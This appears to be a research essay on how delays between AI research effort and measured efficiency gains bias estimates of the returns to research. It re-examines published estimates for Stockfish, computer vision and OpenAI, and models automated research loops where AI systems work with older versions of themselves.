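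The farm studies are also a reason not to treat a stable estimate as evidence about timing. If several lags gave similar values of r for AI, a forecaster could be more confident in r but would still not know how soon extra research would speed up progress.

The lags of several decades in agricultural research do not apply to AI research. Wheat breeders have to wait for crops to grow, and thousands of farmers then decide separately whether to buy the seed. An AI company can test an idea in days or weeks, and once it has trained a model with the idea, it can offer that model to all its customers on the same day. Most of the AI innovations with known dates took months or a few years to reach a frontier model.

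But a short lag can matter as much as a long one if effort is growing fast. Public spending on American farm research grew by 3.8% a year after inflation between 1889 and 2006, according to Alston and colleagues. At that rate, spending is about two and a half times what it was 24 years earlier. Effort at OpenAI is roughly tripling each year, so ignoring a one-year lag there would overstate the effort behind a given gain by more than ignoring a 24-year lag in farming would.

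## How wrong timing biases the estimated returns

The estimated returns to research, r, depend on how fast effort grew rather than how much of it there was, so an analyst can overstate the effort behind a gain and still get r right. A one-year error in timing can leave r unchanged, halve it or double it, depending on how the growth of effort has changed. The examples below are invented, and the true r is 1 unless stated otherwise. Growth rates are continuously compounded, so effort growing at 0.4 a year rises by 49% in a year, and effort growing at 0.8 reaches 2.2 times its starting level.

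### When effort grows steadily

If effort has always grown at a constant rate g_I, a fixed lag of L years does not change the estimate of r, because past effort grew just as fast as current effort. Assuming no lag biases only the estimate of θ, which is multiplied by e^(−λ × g_I × L). With λ = 0.5, g_I = 0.8 and a one-year lag, the estimate of θ is a third too low. Alston and Pardey note that a knowledge stock also grows at the same rate as research when that rate is constant.

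Tadepalli's model has no lag, so he requires effort to grow at a constant rate only within some historical window. With a lag, effort must also have grown at that same rate for the length of the lag before the window began.

Suppose effort and efficiency have both grown at 0.4 a year for a long time, and efficiency lags effort by one year. On 1 January, the growth rate of effort jumps to 0.8. For the next twelve months, effort grows steadily at 0.8 and efficiency at 0.4. An analyst who looks only at that year sees two smooth series and calculates an r of 0.5, when the true value is 1.

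*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the ratio is a reasonable benchmark because algorithmic progress has historically been smooth. This argument is incomplete if efficiency gains lag behind research effort. Smooth progress is then evidence that effort grew smoothly one lag earlier, but effort may have accelerated since.

### When effort speeds up or slows down

Assume for now that efficiency growth always equals r times effort growth one year earlier. The extra effort then starts to raise efficiency growth in the second year after the jump. Efficiency grows by 0.4 in the first year and 0.8 in the second, an average of 0.6. Effort grows by 0.8 in both years, so the same-period estimate of r is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

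More generally, suppose the growth of effort changes from a to b, and the analyst uses the T years after the change, where T is at least as long as the lag. Efficiency grows at r × a for L years and at r × b for the remaining T − L. Dividing the average by b gives

estimated r = r × [1 − (L/T) × (1 − a/b)]

The estimate is too low if effort sped up and too high if it slowed down. The table applies the formula to a one-year lag.

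| Years of data after the change | Effort growth rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | Effort growth falls from 0.8 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.13 |

The errors are larger after a slowdown because the analyst divides by a smaller number. Either error could reverse a conclusion about whether automated research would accelerate. With two years of data, a true r of 1.2 would be estimated as 0.9 after the speed-up, and a true r of 0.8 as 1.2 after the slowdown.

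The growth rate of effort can also rise gradually. If it climbs steadily from 0.6 to 1.0 over four years, it averages 0.8 over those years but 0.7 over the four years that began one year earlier, so the same-period estimate is 0.88.

Research effort at AI companies has probably been accelerating. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes this as a sign that effort is now growing much faster than the tripling per year used in its own calculation. Total effort may have grown less than the OpenAI figure suggests, because coding inference started from a small share and some of the compute presumably came from other research. Still, the newest effort cannot have improved models that were already finished, so matching it with those models' efficiency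 gains makes the estimate of r too low.

In Tadepalli's calculation, such an error would affect two estimates: the returns in efficiency and the returns in capability, which he bases on how fast AI systems become able to do more research tasks. He divides by the growth of research labour in both, so a growth figure that is a third too high would make both estimates a quarter too low. To allow for uncertainty, he draws the growth rate from a range of 0.64 to 1.15 a year. That range is wide enough to include a timing error of this size, but it is symmetric around the central value on a logarithmic scale, whereas a lag combined with accelerating effort always biases the estimate in the same direction.

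### Slow adjustment without any lag

The assumption that efficiency growth immediately matches lagged effort growth is convenient, but it does not follow from the idea production function. Taking logarithms of the function without a lag gives

ln(g_A) = ln(θ) − β × ln(A) + λ × ln(I)

and differentiating with respect to time gives

d ln(g_A)/dt = λ × g_I − β × g_A

The growth rate of efficiency is constant only when the two terms on the right cancel, which is when g_A = r × g_I. If effort starts growing faster, the right side becomes positive and g_A begins to rise, but it takes time to reach its new balance. If g_0 is the growth rate of efficiency when the change occurs, the exact path is

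g_A(t) = r × g_I / [1 + (r × g_I/g_0 − 1) × e^(−λ × g_I × t)]

Near balance, the remaining gap shrinks at the rate λ × g_I, so closing about 63% of it takes 1/(λ × g_I). This time constant is 2.5 years when λ = 0.5 and g_I = 0.8.

The adjustment is slow because progress depends on the level of effort, and faster growth takes time to raise that level. A year after the growth rate of effort jumps from 0.4 to 0.8, effort is 49% higher than it would otherwise have been. With λ = 0.5, this raises efficiency growth by only 22%, and the extra efficiency makes further improvement slightly harder.

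If β is also 0.5, so that r is 1, efficiency growth rises from 0.40 to 0.48 after one year, 0.55 after two and 0.70 after five. It averages 0.48 over the first two years, so the same-period estimate of r is 0.60. Even with no lag, this estimate is further from the true value than the 0.75 in the example with a one-year lag. With both a one-year lag and slow adjustment, the estimate falls to 0.52.

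The time constant also explains why, as Erdil and colleagues prove, the ratio of growth rates approaches the true r as λ becomes very large, provided effort keeps rising. A large λ means a short time constant, so efficiency adjusts almost immediately. For more realistic values of λ, the delay depends heavily on how fast effort grows. With λ = 1, the time constant is 1.25 years when effort grows at 0.8 a year, but about 19 years at the 5.15% a year that Erdil and colleagues give for research in the American economy.

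Forecasts can contain the same assumption of instant adjustment. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a condition under which the growth of AI performance is a fixed multiple of the growth of compute. The multiple contains the term 1 + λ/β, which implies that algorithmic progress adjusts instantly when the growth of compute for experiments changes. If that growth fell from 1.3 to 0.65 a year and λ were 0.5, the time constant of the adjustment would be about three years, so progress would slow more gradually than the formula implies.

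### Telling slow adjustment from a lag

With either slow adjustment or a true lag, efficiency takes years to respond fully to faster growth in effort. In two hypothetical laboratories, r is 1 and the growth rate of effort jumps from 0.4 to 0.8. Laboratory A has no lag, and its λ and β are both 0.5. Laboratory B has a one-year lag, and its λ and β are both 1. The table shows each laboratory's efficiency as a multiple of its level at the time of the jump.

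| Years after the jump | Laboratory A (no lag) | Laboratory B (one-year lag) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 4.44 |
| 4 | 8.86 | 8.97 |

The two never differ by more than about 8% in four years, and after exactly two years they are growing at the same rate. Existing measurements are far too imprecise to detect a difference that small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for how fast algorithms improve across all of model development.

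The laboratories differ most clearly in the first few months, when growth starts rising immediately at Laboratory A but stays the same at Laboratory B, where it doesn't change for a year. Even after six months, though, the growth rates are close, at 0.44 and 0.40. A sudden change in the amount of effort would be more informative than a change in its growth rate. If both laboratories quadrupled their effort overnight, progress at Laboratory A would double at once, while progress at Laboratory B would stay the same for a year and then quadruple.

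### Starting far from balance

The estimated returns are too low in all the examples of rising effort growth, but too high when a series begins while efficiency is already growing unusually fast.

Suppose effort and efficiency are both growing at 0.4 a year, λ and β are both 0.5, and there is no lag. A laboratory then quadruples its effort overnight, and effort resumes growing at 0.4 from the new level. Efficiency growth doubles to 0.8, then gradually falls back over many years as improvements become harder to find. If an analyst's data begin the day after the expansion, the same-period estimate is 1.7 with two years of data and still 1.3 with ten. If the data begin one day earlier, they include the expansion, and the two-year estimate is 0.63.

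A new field can start out of balance without any sudden expansion, because researchers find the easy improvements first. In the extreme case, a constant number of researchers keeps improving the software for years. Effort does not grow, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is infinite.

Averaging the equation for d ln(g_A)/dt over a window of T years gives the size of the error when there is no lag:

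estimated r = r − ln(g_end/g_start) / (β × g_I × T)

Here g_start and g_end are efficiency's growth rates at the start and end of the window, and g_I is the average growth of effort. The estimate is too low if progress sped up during the window and too high if it slowed down. A fixed lag adds a second error, so r on the right-hand side must be multiplied by the average growth of effort one lag earlier, divided by its average growth during the window.

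The two errors can bias the estimate of r in opposite directions. Many figures for research effort at AI companies begin around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when the companies were starting to expand quickly. If efficiency was growing unusually fast early in such a series, the ratio overstates r, while the lag from later hiring makes the ratio understate it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves measuring returns away from balanced growth to future work.

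### When the lag itself changes

If AI agents write code faster, or a company shortens its safety tests, the lag becomes shorter. Let S(t) be the level of efficiency that research done up to date t will eventually deliver, and let g be its growth rate. Measured efficiency today reflects research done up to L years ago, so A(t) = S(t − L(t)). By the chain rule,

measured growth = g × (1 − dL/dt)

where g is the growth rate at the earlier date. Suppose the lag falls from 12 months to 6 over the course of a year, so that dL/dt is −0.5. At the start of the year, the latest measurements reflect research up to the previous January. At the end, they reflect research up to July, so 18 months of research have appeared in 12 months. Measured growth is 1.5 times the true rate, and a true r of 0.8 looks like 1.2.

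Once the lag stops falling, measured growth returns to g. If research triples efficiency every year, measured efficiency rises 5.2-fold in the year of the change and triples again the year after. Efficiency remains 73% higher than it would have been with the old lag. But an analyst who projects the 5.2-fold growth forward would be extrapolating a one-off improvement, because even eliminating a 12-month lag adds at most 12 months of progress.

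The formula also describes the uneven progress that outsiders see. While a company releases nothing, the research behind its best public model gets one month older every month, so dL/dt equals 1 and measured growth is zero. When the company releases a new model, the lag drops and several months of progress appear on one day. If OpenAI's pretraining gains accumulated for two years before reaching a model, as has been argued, they followed a long version of this cycle.

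A shrinking lag could explain part of a measured acceleration, but probably not all of a large one. If research had not become any faster, the lag would have had to fall by almost 11 months in one year to produce METR's 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. A fall of three months would account for a factor of 1.25 and leave a factor of about 1.5 unexplained.

A shortening lag can also hide the error caused by accelerating effort. In the earlier case, where efficiency growth immediately matches lagged effort growth, suppose the lag falls from 12 months to 6 in the year after effort growth jumps from 0.4 to 0.8. The efficiency gains measured that year then come from 12 months of research at the old rate and 6 months at the new one. Efficiency and effort both grow by 0.8, so the estimate is exactly 1, which is correct only because the two errors cancel.

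### Different lags for labour and compute

A new researcher may need months to become productive, whereas a company with a queue of experiments can use new chips as soon as they are running. Labour and compute can therefore have different lags. In the version of the function where they combine as a weighted product, the growth of effective effort is

g_I(t) = w × g_K(t − L_K) + (1 − w) × g_N(t − L_N)

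g_K and g_N are the growth rates of compute and staff, L_K and L_N are their lags, and w is the weight on compute. If both inputs have always grown at constant rates, the lags again make no difference to r.

The figures that Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* provide an example with realistic magnitudes. Compute grows at 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and efficiency at 1.1, and compute has a weight of two thirds. Suppose that in the previous year compute grew at only 0.9 and staff at 1.25. The estimated returns then depend on which input has a one-year lag, again assuming that efficiency adjusts immediately.

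| Input with a one-year lag | Growth of effective effort | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Staff only | 1.28 | 0.86 |
| Compute only | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1.02 | 1.08 |

An analyst who shifts both inputs by one year would conclude that r is slightly above 1. If only staff have a lag, the correct figure is well below 1. So knowing the average lag of research as a whole isn't enough when its inputs have accelerated at different times.

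A new copy of an AI agent doesn't need months of on-the-job training, so its lag may be closer to that of compute than to a new hire's. If so, the average lag would fall as agents do more of the work, even if the lag for each type of input stayed the same.

### What happens to λ and β

Wrong timing usually distorts estimates of the separate exponents more than estimates of their ratio. The ratio depends mainly on long-run growth rates, which a shift of a year barely changes if growth is fairly steady. Estimating λ requires knowing how progress responds when effort departs from its trend, and a lag moves that response to a later date.

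If a laboratory doubles its effort for one year and then returns to trend, and progress lags effort by one year, progress rises only in the year after the surge, when effort is back to normal. A regression that pairs each year's progress with the same year's effort would therefore estimate a λ close to zero. If effort and efficiency both have strong upward trends, the estimate of β tends to shrink as well, because the regression has to keep λ × g_I close to β × g_A to fit those trends. The estimate of r may then be about right even though both estimated exponents are far too small.

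An analyst could make a similar mistake with the two laboratories in the earlier table. Laboratory B has a λ of 1 and a one-year lag, but if the analyst assumed no lag, a λ of 0.5 would fit its results well.

An error in λ changes the predicted speed of any acceleration, even if r is right. If AI systems do all the research, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With an r of 1.2 and a λ of 1, the growth rate rises 12% per doubling. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, it rises only 6%.

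When λ and β are both poorly measured, their ratio, r, can be unstable too. Erdil and colleagues fitted the function to American productivity from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and research effort had a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 annual observations held about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones. Across 100 repetitions with resampled data, the standard error of r was 17.4. λ was negative in six of them, and excluding those six reduced the standard error to 0.056. A wrong lag would push the estimate of λ towards zero and make negative values more common.

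### Longer windows

The simplest remedy is to use more years of data. With a one-year lag and a single jump in the growth of effort, lengthening the window from two years to eight reduces the error from 25% to 6%. The error from slow adjustment takes longer to average out. In the example with λ = 0.5 and no lag, the estimate is still only 0.83 after ten years.

More data can make the estimate worse if effort has been accelerating throughout. In the example where effort growth climbed from 0.6 to 1.0 over four years, the estimate was 0.88. If growth had started climbing at the same rate four years earlier, from 0.2, the estimate from all eight years would be 0.83, because the lag matters more when average growth is lower.

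A long window may also combine periods that differ for other reasons. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Tadepalli uses the faster figure because it better represents the period in which frontier systems worked on research tasks. The longer window would have lowered the growth rate by a third. An analyst who uses it to reduce the effect of a lag also includes data from an older kind of AI development.

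### Shifted inputs and cumulative effort

An analyst who knows the lag can compare efficiency growth with effort growth from that much earlier. In the two-year example with a one-year lag, effort growth averaged 0.6 over the two years that began a year earlier, so the estimate becomes 0.6/0.6, or 1. If the analyst instead shifts effort by two years, the estimate is 1.5, and the error is larger than it would be with no correction.

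Shifting can also seem to work when there is no lag. In the slow-adjustment example, the uncorrected estimate was 0.60. A shift of one year raises it to 0.80, and a shift of 19 months gives the correct value of 1. An analyst who knew the true r from another source would conclude that research has no effect for 19 months, when in fact its effect starts immediately and builds up slowly.

Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates of r come from a period of rapid compute scaling, which makes it hard to separate software progress from the effects of compute. If companies hire researchers and start much larger training runs a year later, a one-year lag may fit the data well because of the larger runs.

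*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* compiles figures on labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which can be used to compare the companies. Estimating lags would also require a separate efficiency series for each company.

Slow adjustment needs a different correction. Erdil and colleagues show that if λ is known, an analyst can replace current effort with cumulative effort, after raising the effort at each date to the power λ. Call the cumulative total J. If the function has held since the field began, with efficiency starting near zero, then between any two dates

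r = λ × ln(A₂/A₁) / ln(J₂/J₁)

In the slow-adjustment example, the cumulative method gives exactly 1, the true value, if the analyst uses the correct λ of 0.5. It gives 1.07 with a λ of 0.3 and 0.88 with a λ of 1, both much closer to the truth than the same-period estimate of 0.60. The method also reduces the error from an ignored lag, because cumulative effort changes less abruptly than the growth rate of current effort. With both a one-year lag and slow adjustment, it gives 0.88, compared with 0.52 for the same-period estimate.

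The main drawback is that the analyst needs a history of effort going back to the start of the field, or a good guess at it. The same function with the same parameters must also have applied the whole time, and Erdil and colleagues caution that few fields meet this condition either.

### A range of lags

An analyst who does not know the lag can try several. In the two-year example where the true lag is one year and efficiency adjusts immediately, the estimated returns are 0.75 with no lag, 0.86 with six months, 1.00 with twelve and 1.20 with eighteen. If evidence on the stages of development rules out only a lag of zero, the remaining estimates still allow for either a slowdown or an acceleration under full automation.

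This range leaves out errors in the growth rates, slow adjustment, and any difference between the lags for labour and compute, so it isn't a confidence interval. It also treats the lag as fixed. If the lag had fallen by six months during a two-year window of otherwise steady growth, the measured rate of progress would be 25% too high, and so would every estimate in the range.

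## What timing the published AI estimates assume

The main published estimates of r for software contain no lag. They either compare progress in some period with research in the same period, or assume that both grow at constant rates, in which case a lag wouldn't change the estimate. How much error this causes depends on the field. A chess programmer can measure an improvement within days, whereas a researcher at an AI company may wait a year or more.

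### Stockfish's tests and ratings

The data on the chess engine Stockfish are unusually good because anyone who wants to change the program submits the new version to Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. Fishtest plays the new version against the current one in thousands of fast games. A version that does well enough usually has to pass a second test with slower games before the maintainers accept it. Erdil and colleagues measure research effort by the number of tests Fishtest completes each day. This count includes tests of ideas that failed, which histories of successful innovations leave out.

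They measure efficiency using matches that Stockfish's developers run periodically to measure the program's improvement. A gain of E rating points counts as multiplying efficiency by exp(E/143), so a gain of about 99 points is one doubling. This gives 255 measurements over roughly a decade, or one every two weeks on average.

They then fit a version of the idea production function with random noise. Between measurements at dates t₁ and t₂, apart from the noise,

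A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β × θ × ∫ I(t)^λ dt

The integral raises each day's number of tests to the power λ and adds up the results between the two dates. In the model, a test therefore has its full effect by the next measurement.

Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, gives a λ of 0.392, a β of 0.476 and an r of 0.825. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23% a year) gives an r of 2.4, almost three times as high.

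The ratio overstates r because progress started fast and was slowing down, so no lag is needed to explain the gap. With the fitted λ and testing growing at 23% a year, efficiency would take about 11 years to get most of the way to steady growth, which is as long as the whole series. With the fitted exponents, ten years at these average rates would cut efficiency's growth rate by about four fifths.

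The evidence that testing matters at all is moderately strong. A statistical test rejects a λ of zero with a p-value of 0.004. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and predicted the rest, the held-out data were about 16 times as probable with a free λ as with λ set to zero. They also warn that the number of tests may depend on how promising the work looks. If an early success attracted volunteers, some of the testing would be a result of the progress it is supposed to explain, and an analyst could mistake this effect for testing that produces progress after a very short lag.

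### Why Stockfish's delay is short

Fishtest usually takes a few hours to a few days to test a change. Once the maintainers accept the change, it goes into the next development version, and anyone can download that and measure its strength. Stockfish's official releases are months apart, but the developers play matches to rate the versions in between, so the release schedule doesn't delay the data.

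At 23% a year, testing grows by only about 1% in two weeks, so a lag of that length hardly affects the long-run trend. It could still make the estimate of λ too low if a burst of testing in one fortnight produces gains in the next. Erdil and colleagues do not report results for other lags, but they published their code, so someone could shift the test counts by two, four or eight weeks and compare the fits. However, the data give only moderate evidence of any effect, so they may not show which lag is right.

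The test count also leaves out the time a programmer spends on an idea before submitting it. This may be an hour for a small adjustment to one number, but it could be months for a new search method.

### The jump in 2020

Stockfish's largest single gain came from outside the project. In 2018 Yu Nasu designed NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions in computer shogi. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can reuse most of its earlier calculation, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Another shogi programmer, Hisayori Noda, adapted it to Stockfish, and the maintainers merged it into the main program in August 2020.

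The lag for this gain could be a few weeks or more than two years, depending on whose work counts as the effort. Stockfish's developers tested the network over the summer and saw the benefit almost at once, but Nasu had published the design two years before. Adding a two-year lag to the model would not help, because it would match the jump with chess tests from 2018, which did not involve neural networks. An estimate for OpenAI starting in 2017 would have the same problem with the transformer, since no lag in OpenAI's staff numbers would account for work done at Google.

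Erdil and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing a noise distribution that allows rare, large jumps. The model can then attribute most of the 2020 gain to luck rather than to the tests running at the time.

### Estimates from counts of authors

Erdil and colleagues have only a single average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software. They use the number of people who published papers on the subject as the input and combine it with broad prior assumptions about λ and β. The resulting estimates of r are 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 3.54 for SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) and 1.08 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints).

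A single rate of progress isn't enough to identify a lag, but the length of the period it covers shows how much a lag could matter. Shifting the input by one year would replace about 5% of the data for SAT solvers (1997 to 2018), 10% for computer vision (2012 to 2022) and 25% for reinforcement learning (2015 to 2019). The estimated rate for SAT solvers is too crude for such a correction to be worthwhile, because it combines a claim that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware with an assumption that hardware efficiency doubled every two years.

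Counting authors helps with timing because the delay between doing research and publishing it should roughly cancel out. Researchers enter the count when their papers appear, and the vision models in the efficiency data presumably come mostly from papers too, so the delay affects both series. The remaining lag is the time it takes for one paper's ideas to improve the models in later papers.

### The vision estimate, reused

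Later authors have built on the vision figure, so its timing assumption has spread. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote an influential 2025 paper on whether automated research would cause an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4 and says they divided efficiency growth in several fields by input growth, which is a same-period estimate.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden then gave a central estimate of 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training can also produce more capable models. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining, then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. They lower it again to 1.7 to account for a fixed scale of hardware, and finally to 1.2 because they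 expect returns to worsen by 2030.

None of these steps adjusts for a delay between research and results, and one also combines figures from different periods. To get from 3 to 1.7, Forethought multiplies by 9/16, because OpenAI had found that efficiency on a fixed vision task doubled every 16 months rather than every 9. OpenAI's figure covers 2012 to 2019, but the growth in researchers is measured from 2012 to 2022. If the number of vision researchers grew faster before 2019 than afterwards, the result should be lower than 1.7.

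An error in the starting figure changes the final estimate almost in proportion. If correcting for a lag raised the starting figure of 1.4 by a quarter, the final estimate would rise from 1.2 to about 1.5. That is well inside the published range of 0.4 to 3.6, which Davidson and Houlden set by dividing and multiplying their central estimate by three.

### OpenAI's staff and compute

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate r in two ways. Using counts of published papers as the input, they get 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The second estimate uses OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025 as the input. Effort grows at 1.15 a year and efficiency at 1.1, so r is 0.96. The efficiency figure is for language models in general rather than OpenAI's own models over those three years.

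Ho and Whitfill assume that software progress has been constant, but they call the evidence for this weak and suggest that reasoning models may have sped it up. With only three years of data, a one-year lag would replace a third of the input data. If effort grew half as fast in the year before the series begins as it did later, its average growth rate would fall to 0.96 and r would rise to 1.15.

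This would change the conclusion only if compute for experiments were not a constraint. If that compute is fixed, r must exceed 3 under Ho and Whitfill's weighting, so the relevant effort would need to have grown at less than 0.37 a year, under a third of the measured rate. A lag of about a year could hardly make that much difference.

The table sets out the timing of each estimate.

| Estimate | Research input | Measure of progress | Period | r | Timing assumed |
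|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | Tests per day | Rating gains, converted to speed | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Full effect by the next measurement |
| Same, computer vision | Authors | Training compute for fixed performance | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | Same period |
| Same, reinforcement learning | Authors | Practice needed to learn a task | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | Same period |
| Same, SAT solvers | Authors | Inferred from hardware progress | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | Same period |
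| Same, linear programming | Authors | Solving speed | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | Same period |
| Forethought | As for computer vision | As for computer vision, then adjusted | Mostly 2012–2022 | 1.2 | Same period, with one mismatch |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and compute | Training efficiency of language models | 2022–2025 (input) | 0.96 | Constant growth |
| Tadepalli | Staff at AI companies | Four efficiency estimates | Since late 2022 (input); 2012–2025 (progress) | 1.07 | Constant growth, periods mismatched |

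### Re-dating Tadepalli's estimate

Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 to get an r of 1.07. A lag could change this estimate considerably. Suppose that the 0.92 describes the two years after the release of ChatGPT, and that progress follows research by one year. Half of the relevant research then took place before the release. If effort grew at 0.4 a year before the release and 0.86 after it, the average was 0.63, and r is 0.92/0.63, or about 1.46.

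The 0.4 is an assumption. The table shows what happens with other values, two of which have some basis in data.

| Growth of effort in the earlier period | Basis | Re-dated r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.72 |
| 0.40 | Assumption | 1.46 |
| 0.64 | Authors of computer vision papers, 2012–2022 | 1.23 |
| 0.86 | No change from the later period | 1.07 |
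| 1.20 | Assumption | 0.89 |

Effort may even have grown faster in the earlier period, because a young company can double its staff by hiring a few dozen people. The re-dated r falls below 1 if the earlier growth rate was above 0.98, or about 2.7-fold a year. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, gives headcounts for OpenAI from 2016 and DeepMind from 2014. An analyst could use these to replace the 0.4, but they don't separate researchers from other employees, so this would work only if the proportion of researchers had stayed about the same.

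The dates of Tadepalli's efficiency data complicate this exercise. Half of the weight in his 0.92 figure is on an estimate that inference efficiency grew at 1.17 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. With a one-year lag, the research behind those gains ran from April 2023 to November 2024, entirely after ChatGPT's release. If staff grew steadily from late 2022, this lag makes no difference. The lag would have to be about 26 months for half of that research to fall before the release.

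The other half of the weight comes from three estimates of training efficiency, nearly all from before the hiring boom. Their growth rates are 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, which average 0.67. Dividing each half by the growth of effort in its own period, again assuming that effort grew at 0.4 before the boom, gives 1.17/0.86, or 1.36, for inference and 0.67/0.4, or 1.67, for training. These average 1.51, close to the 1.46 from the simpler calculation. A one-year lag therefore affects this estimate much less than combining progress from one decade with hiring from another.

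An increase from 1.07 to 1.46 is modest compared with the published 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, covering a little over a third of the distance to the upper end on a logarithmic scale. But the interval describes uncertainty around a central value, and re-dating moves that value. The efficiency return is above 1 in 56% of Tadepalli's simulations. If the centre moved to 1.46 and the spread stayed the same, the share would be about 80%. The re-dated figure for the growth of research labour, 0.63, is just below his range, which starts at 0.64.

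Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency growth matters more. The slowest of the four estimates alone would give an r of 0.10, and the fastest alone would give 1.36. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs in his model, compared with 11% for knowing the growth rate of research labour. The slowest estimate also has a timing problem, because it leaves out the gains that grow with training scale, which take longest to arrive in full.

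### Records that would identify the lag

Existing company data isn't enough to determine the lag between research effort and efficiency gains. Whitfill and Wu's figures come closest, but they had to assume that each company's research compute was a third of its training compute. They calculated training compute by adding up the compute used to train each year's models, and repeated the previous year's figure where a company released no major model. Research compute in their data therefore rises in the same year as the model it helped to produce, even if the experiments took place a year earlier. A lag estimated from these figures would be meaningless, though the timing matters less for their own question of how easily compute can replace labour.

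An AI company could measure the lag directly if it kept a dated record of each improvement. The record would show when work began, when a small experiment first produced a saving, when the change entered a large training run and when the company measured its effect there. The company would also need to record the staff time and compute it spent, including on ideas it abandoned.

Suppose such a record shows that three improvements went into a new model. One cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 and took 14 months from the start of work to the final measurement. The other two cut it by factors of 1.2 and 1.1, and took 6 and 3 months. The simple average delay is 7.7 months. Weighting each delay by the logarithm of the saving gives 10.3 months, which is better for dating the model's progress because the largest gain also took the longest. The company would have to measure each saving by removing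 that change from the finished design, because the savings overlap.

Measuring efficiency between releases would also help. Stockfish's developers do this with their regular matches. An AI company could similarly train a small reference model every month with its best current methods and record how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score. The public contest in which Muon first appeared already produces dated records of this kind. Such a series would show when ideas became usable, but it would miss gains that appear only at large scale, so the company would still need dates from its main training runs.

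Experiments could remove some of the remaining doubt about cause and effect. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how many innovations they produce. If the company running the experiment also recorded when the results arrived, it could measure how long extra compute takes to produce a usable idea, but not how long it then takes for that idea to be used in a training run.

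Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and how much slow processes such as training runs hold back progress. Their long discussion of why published estimates of r might be wrong does not include the delay between research and measured gains. Adding dates to the proposed reports would probably take a company little work, since it already has logs of its experiments and training runs. Companies may not want competitors to see which ideas worked and when, but they could give the records to auditors, who could publish only the average delay.

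## What delay does to an automated research loop

When AI systems do the research, a delay to one improvement also holds back later ones, because the company gets less research done until it has trained the improved system and put it to work. A lag in human research postpones the gains but doesn't reduce the amount of research, since a company can employ the same engineers whether last year's ideas reach a model in March or in September.

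### Research by older software

With full automation, fixed compute and no delay, research effort is proportional to current efficiency. With a delay, it is proportional to the efficiency of some time ago. In suitable units,

I(t) = A(t−τ)

where τ (tau) is the time from finding an improvement to having AI systems that use it do research. A(t) now means the efficiency of the best methods the laboratory has found, including those that have not yet reached a model. The idea production function becomes

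(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ × A(t)^(−β) × A(t−τ)^λ

If efficiency grows by 2% a year, six-month-old software is only 1% less efficient than the newest, so the delay hardly reduces research effort. If efficiency grows 20-fold a year, six-month-old software needs about 4.5 times as much compute as the newest, so the same chips can run fewer than a quarter as many AI researchers.

### Steady growth when r is 1

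Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so that r is 1, and θ is 3 a year. Without a delay, the two powers of A cancel, and efficiency grows at a rate of 3 a year (20-fold) indefinitely. With a delay, once growth has settled at a constant rate g, A(t−τ) equals A(t) × e^(−g×τ). Putting this into the equation gives

g = θ × e^(−λ × g × τ)

With a delay τ of six months, the growth rate is about 1.9 a year, or 6.5-fold annual growth. The delay permanently lowers the growth rate by more than a third.

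Growth reaches that rate quickly. Suppose that when automation begins, the AI systems doing the research use the best methods available, with an efficiency of 1. Growth starts at 3 a year. Six months later, the best methods are three times as efficient, but the original systems are still doing the research and improvements are harder to find, so growth has fallen to 1.7. Systems built with better methods then start work, and growth settles near 1.9 within about three months.

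The table shows how the cost of a six-month delay depends on the speed of growth, with λ and β still at 0.5.

| Growth rate without delay | Growth rate with a six-month delay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 2% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 37% |
| 30 | 6.3 | 79% |

Raising θ from 3 to 30 makes research ten times as productive but progress only 3.3 times as fast. The faster the laboratory finds improvements, the further its AI researchers fall behind the methods they have discovered.

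When r is below 1, progress slows down with or without a delay, and the delay matters less as it does.

### Why a fixed delay rules out infinite growth

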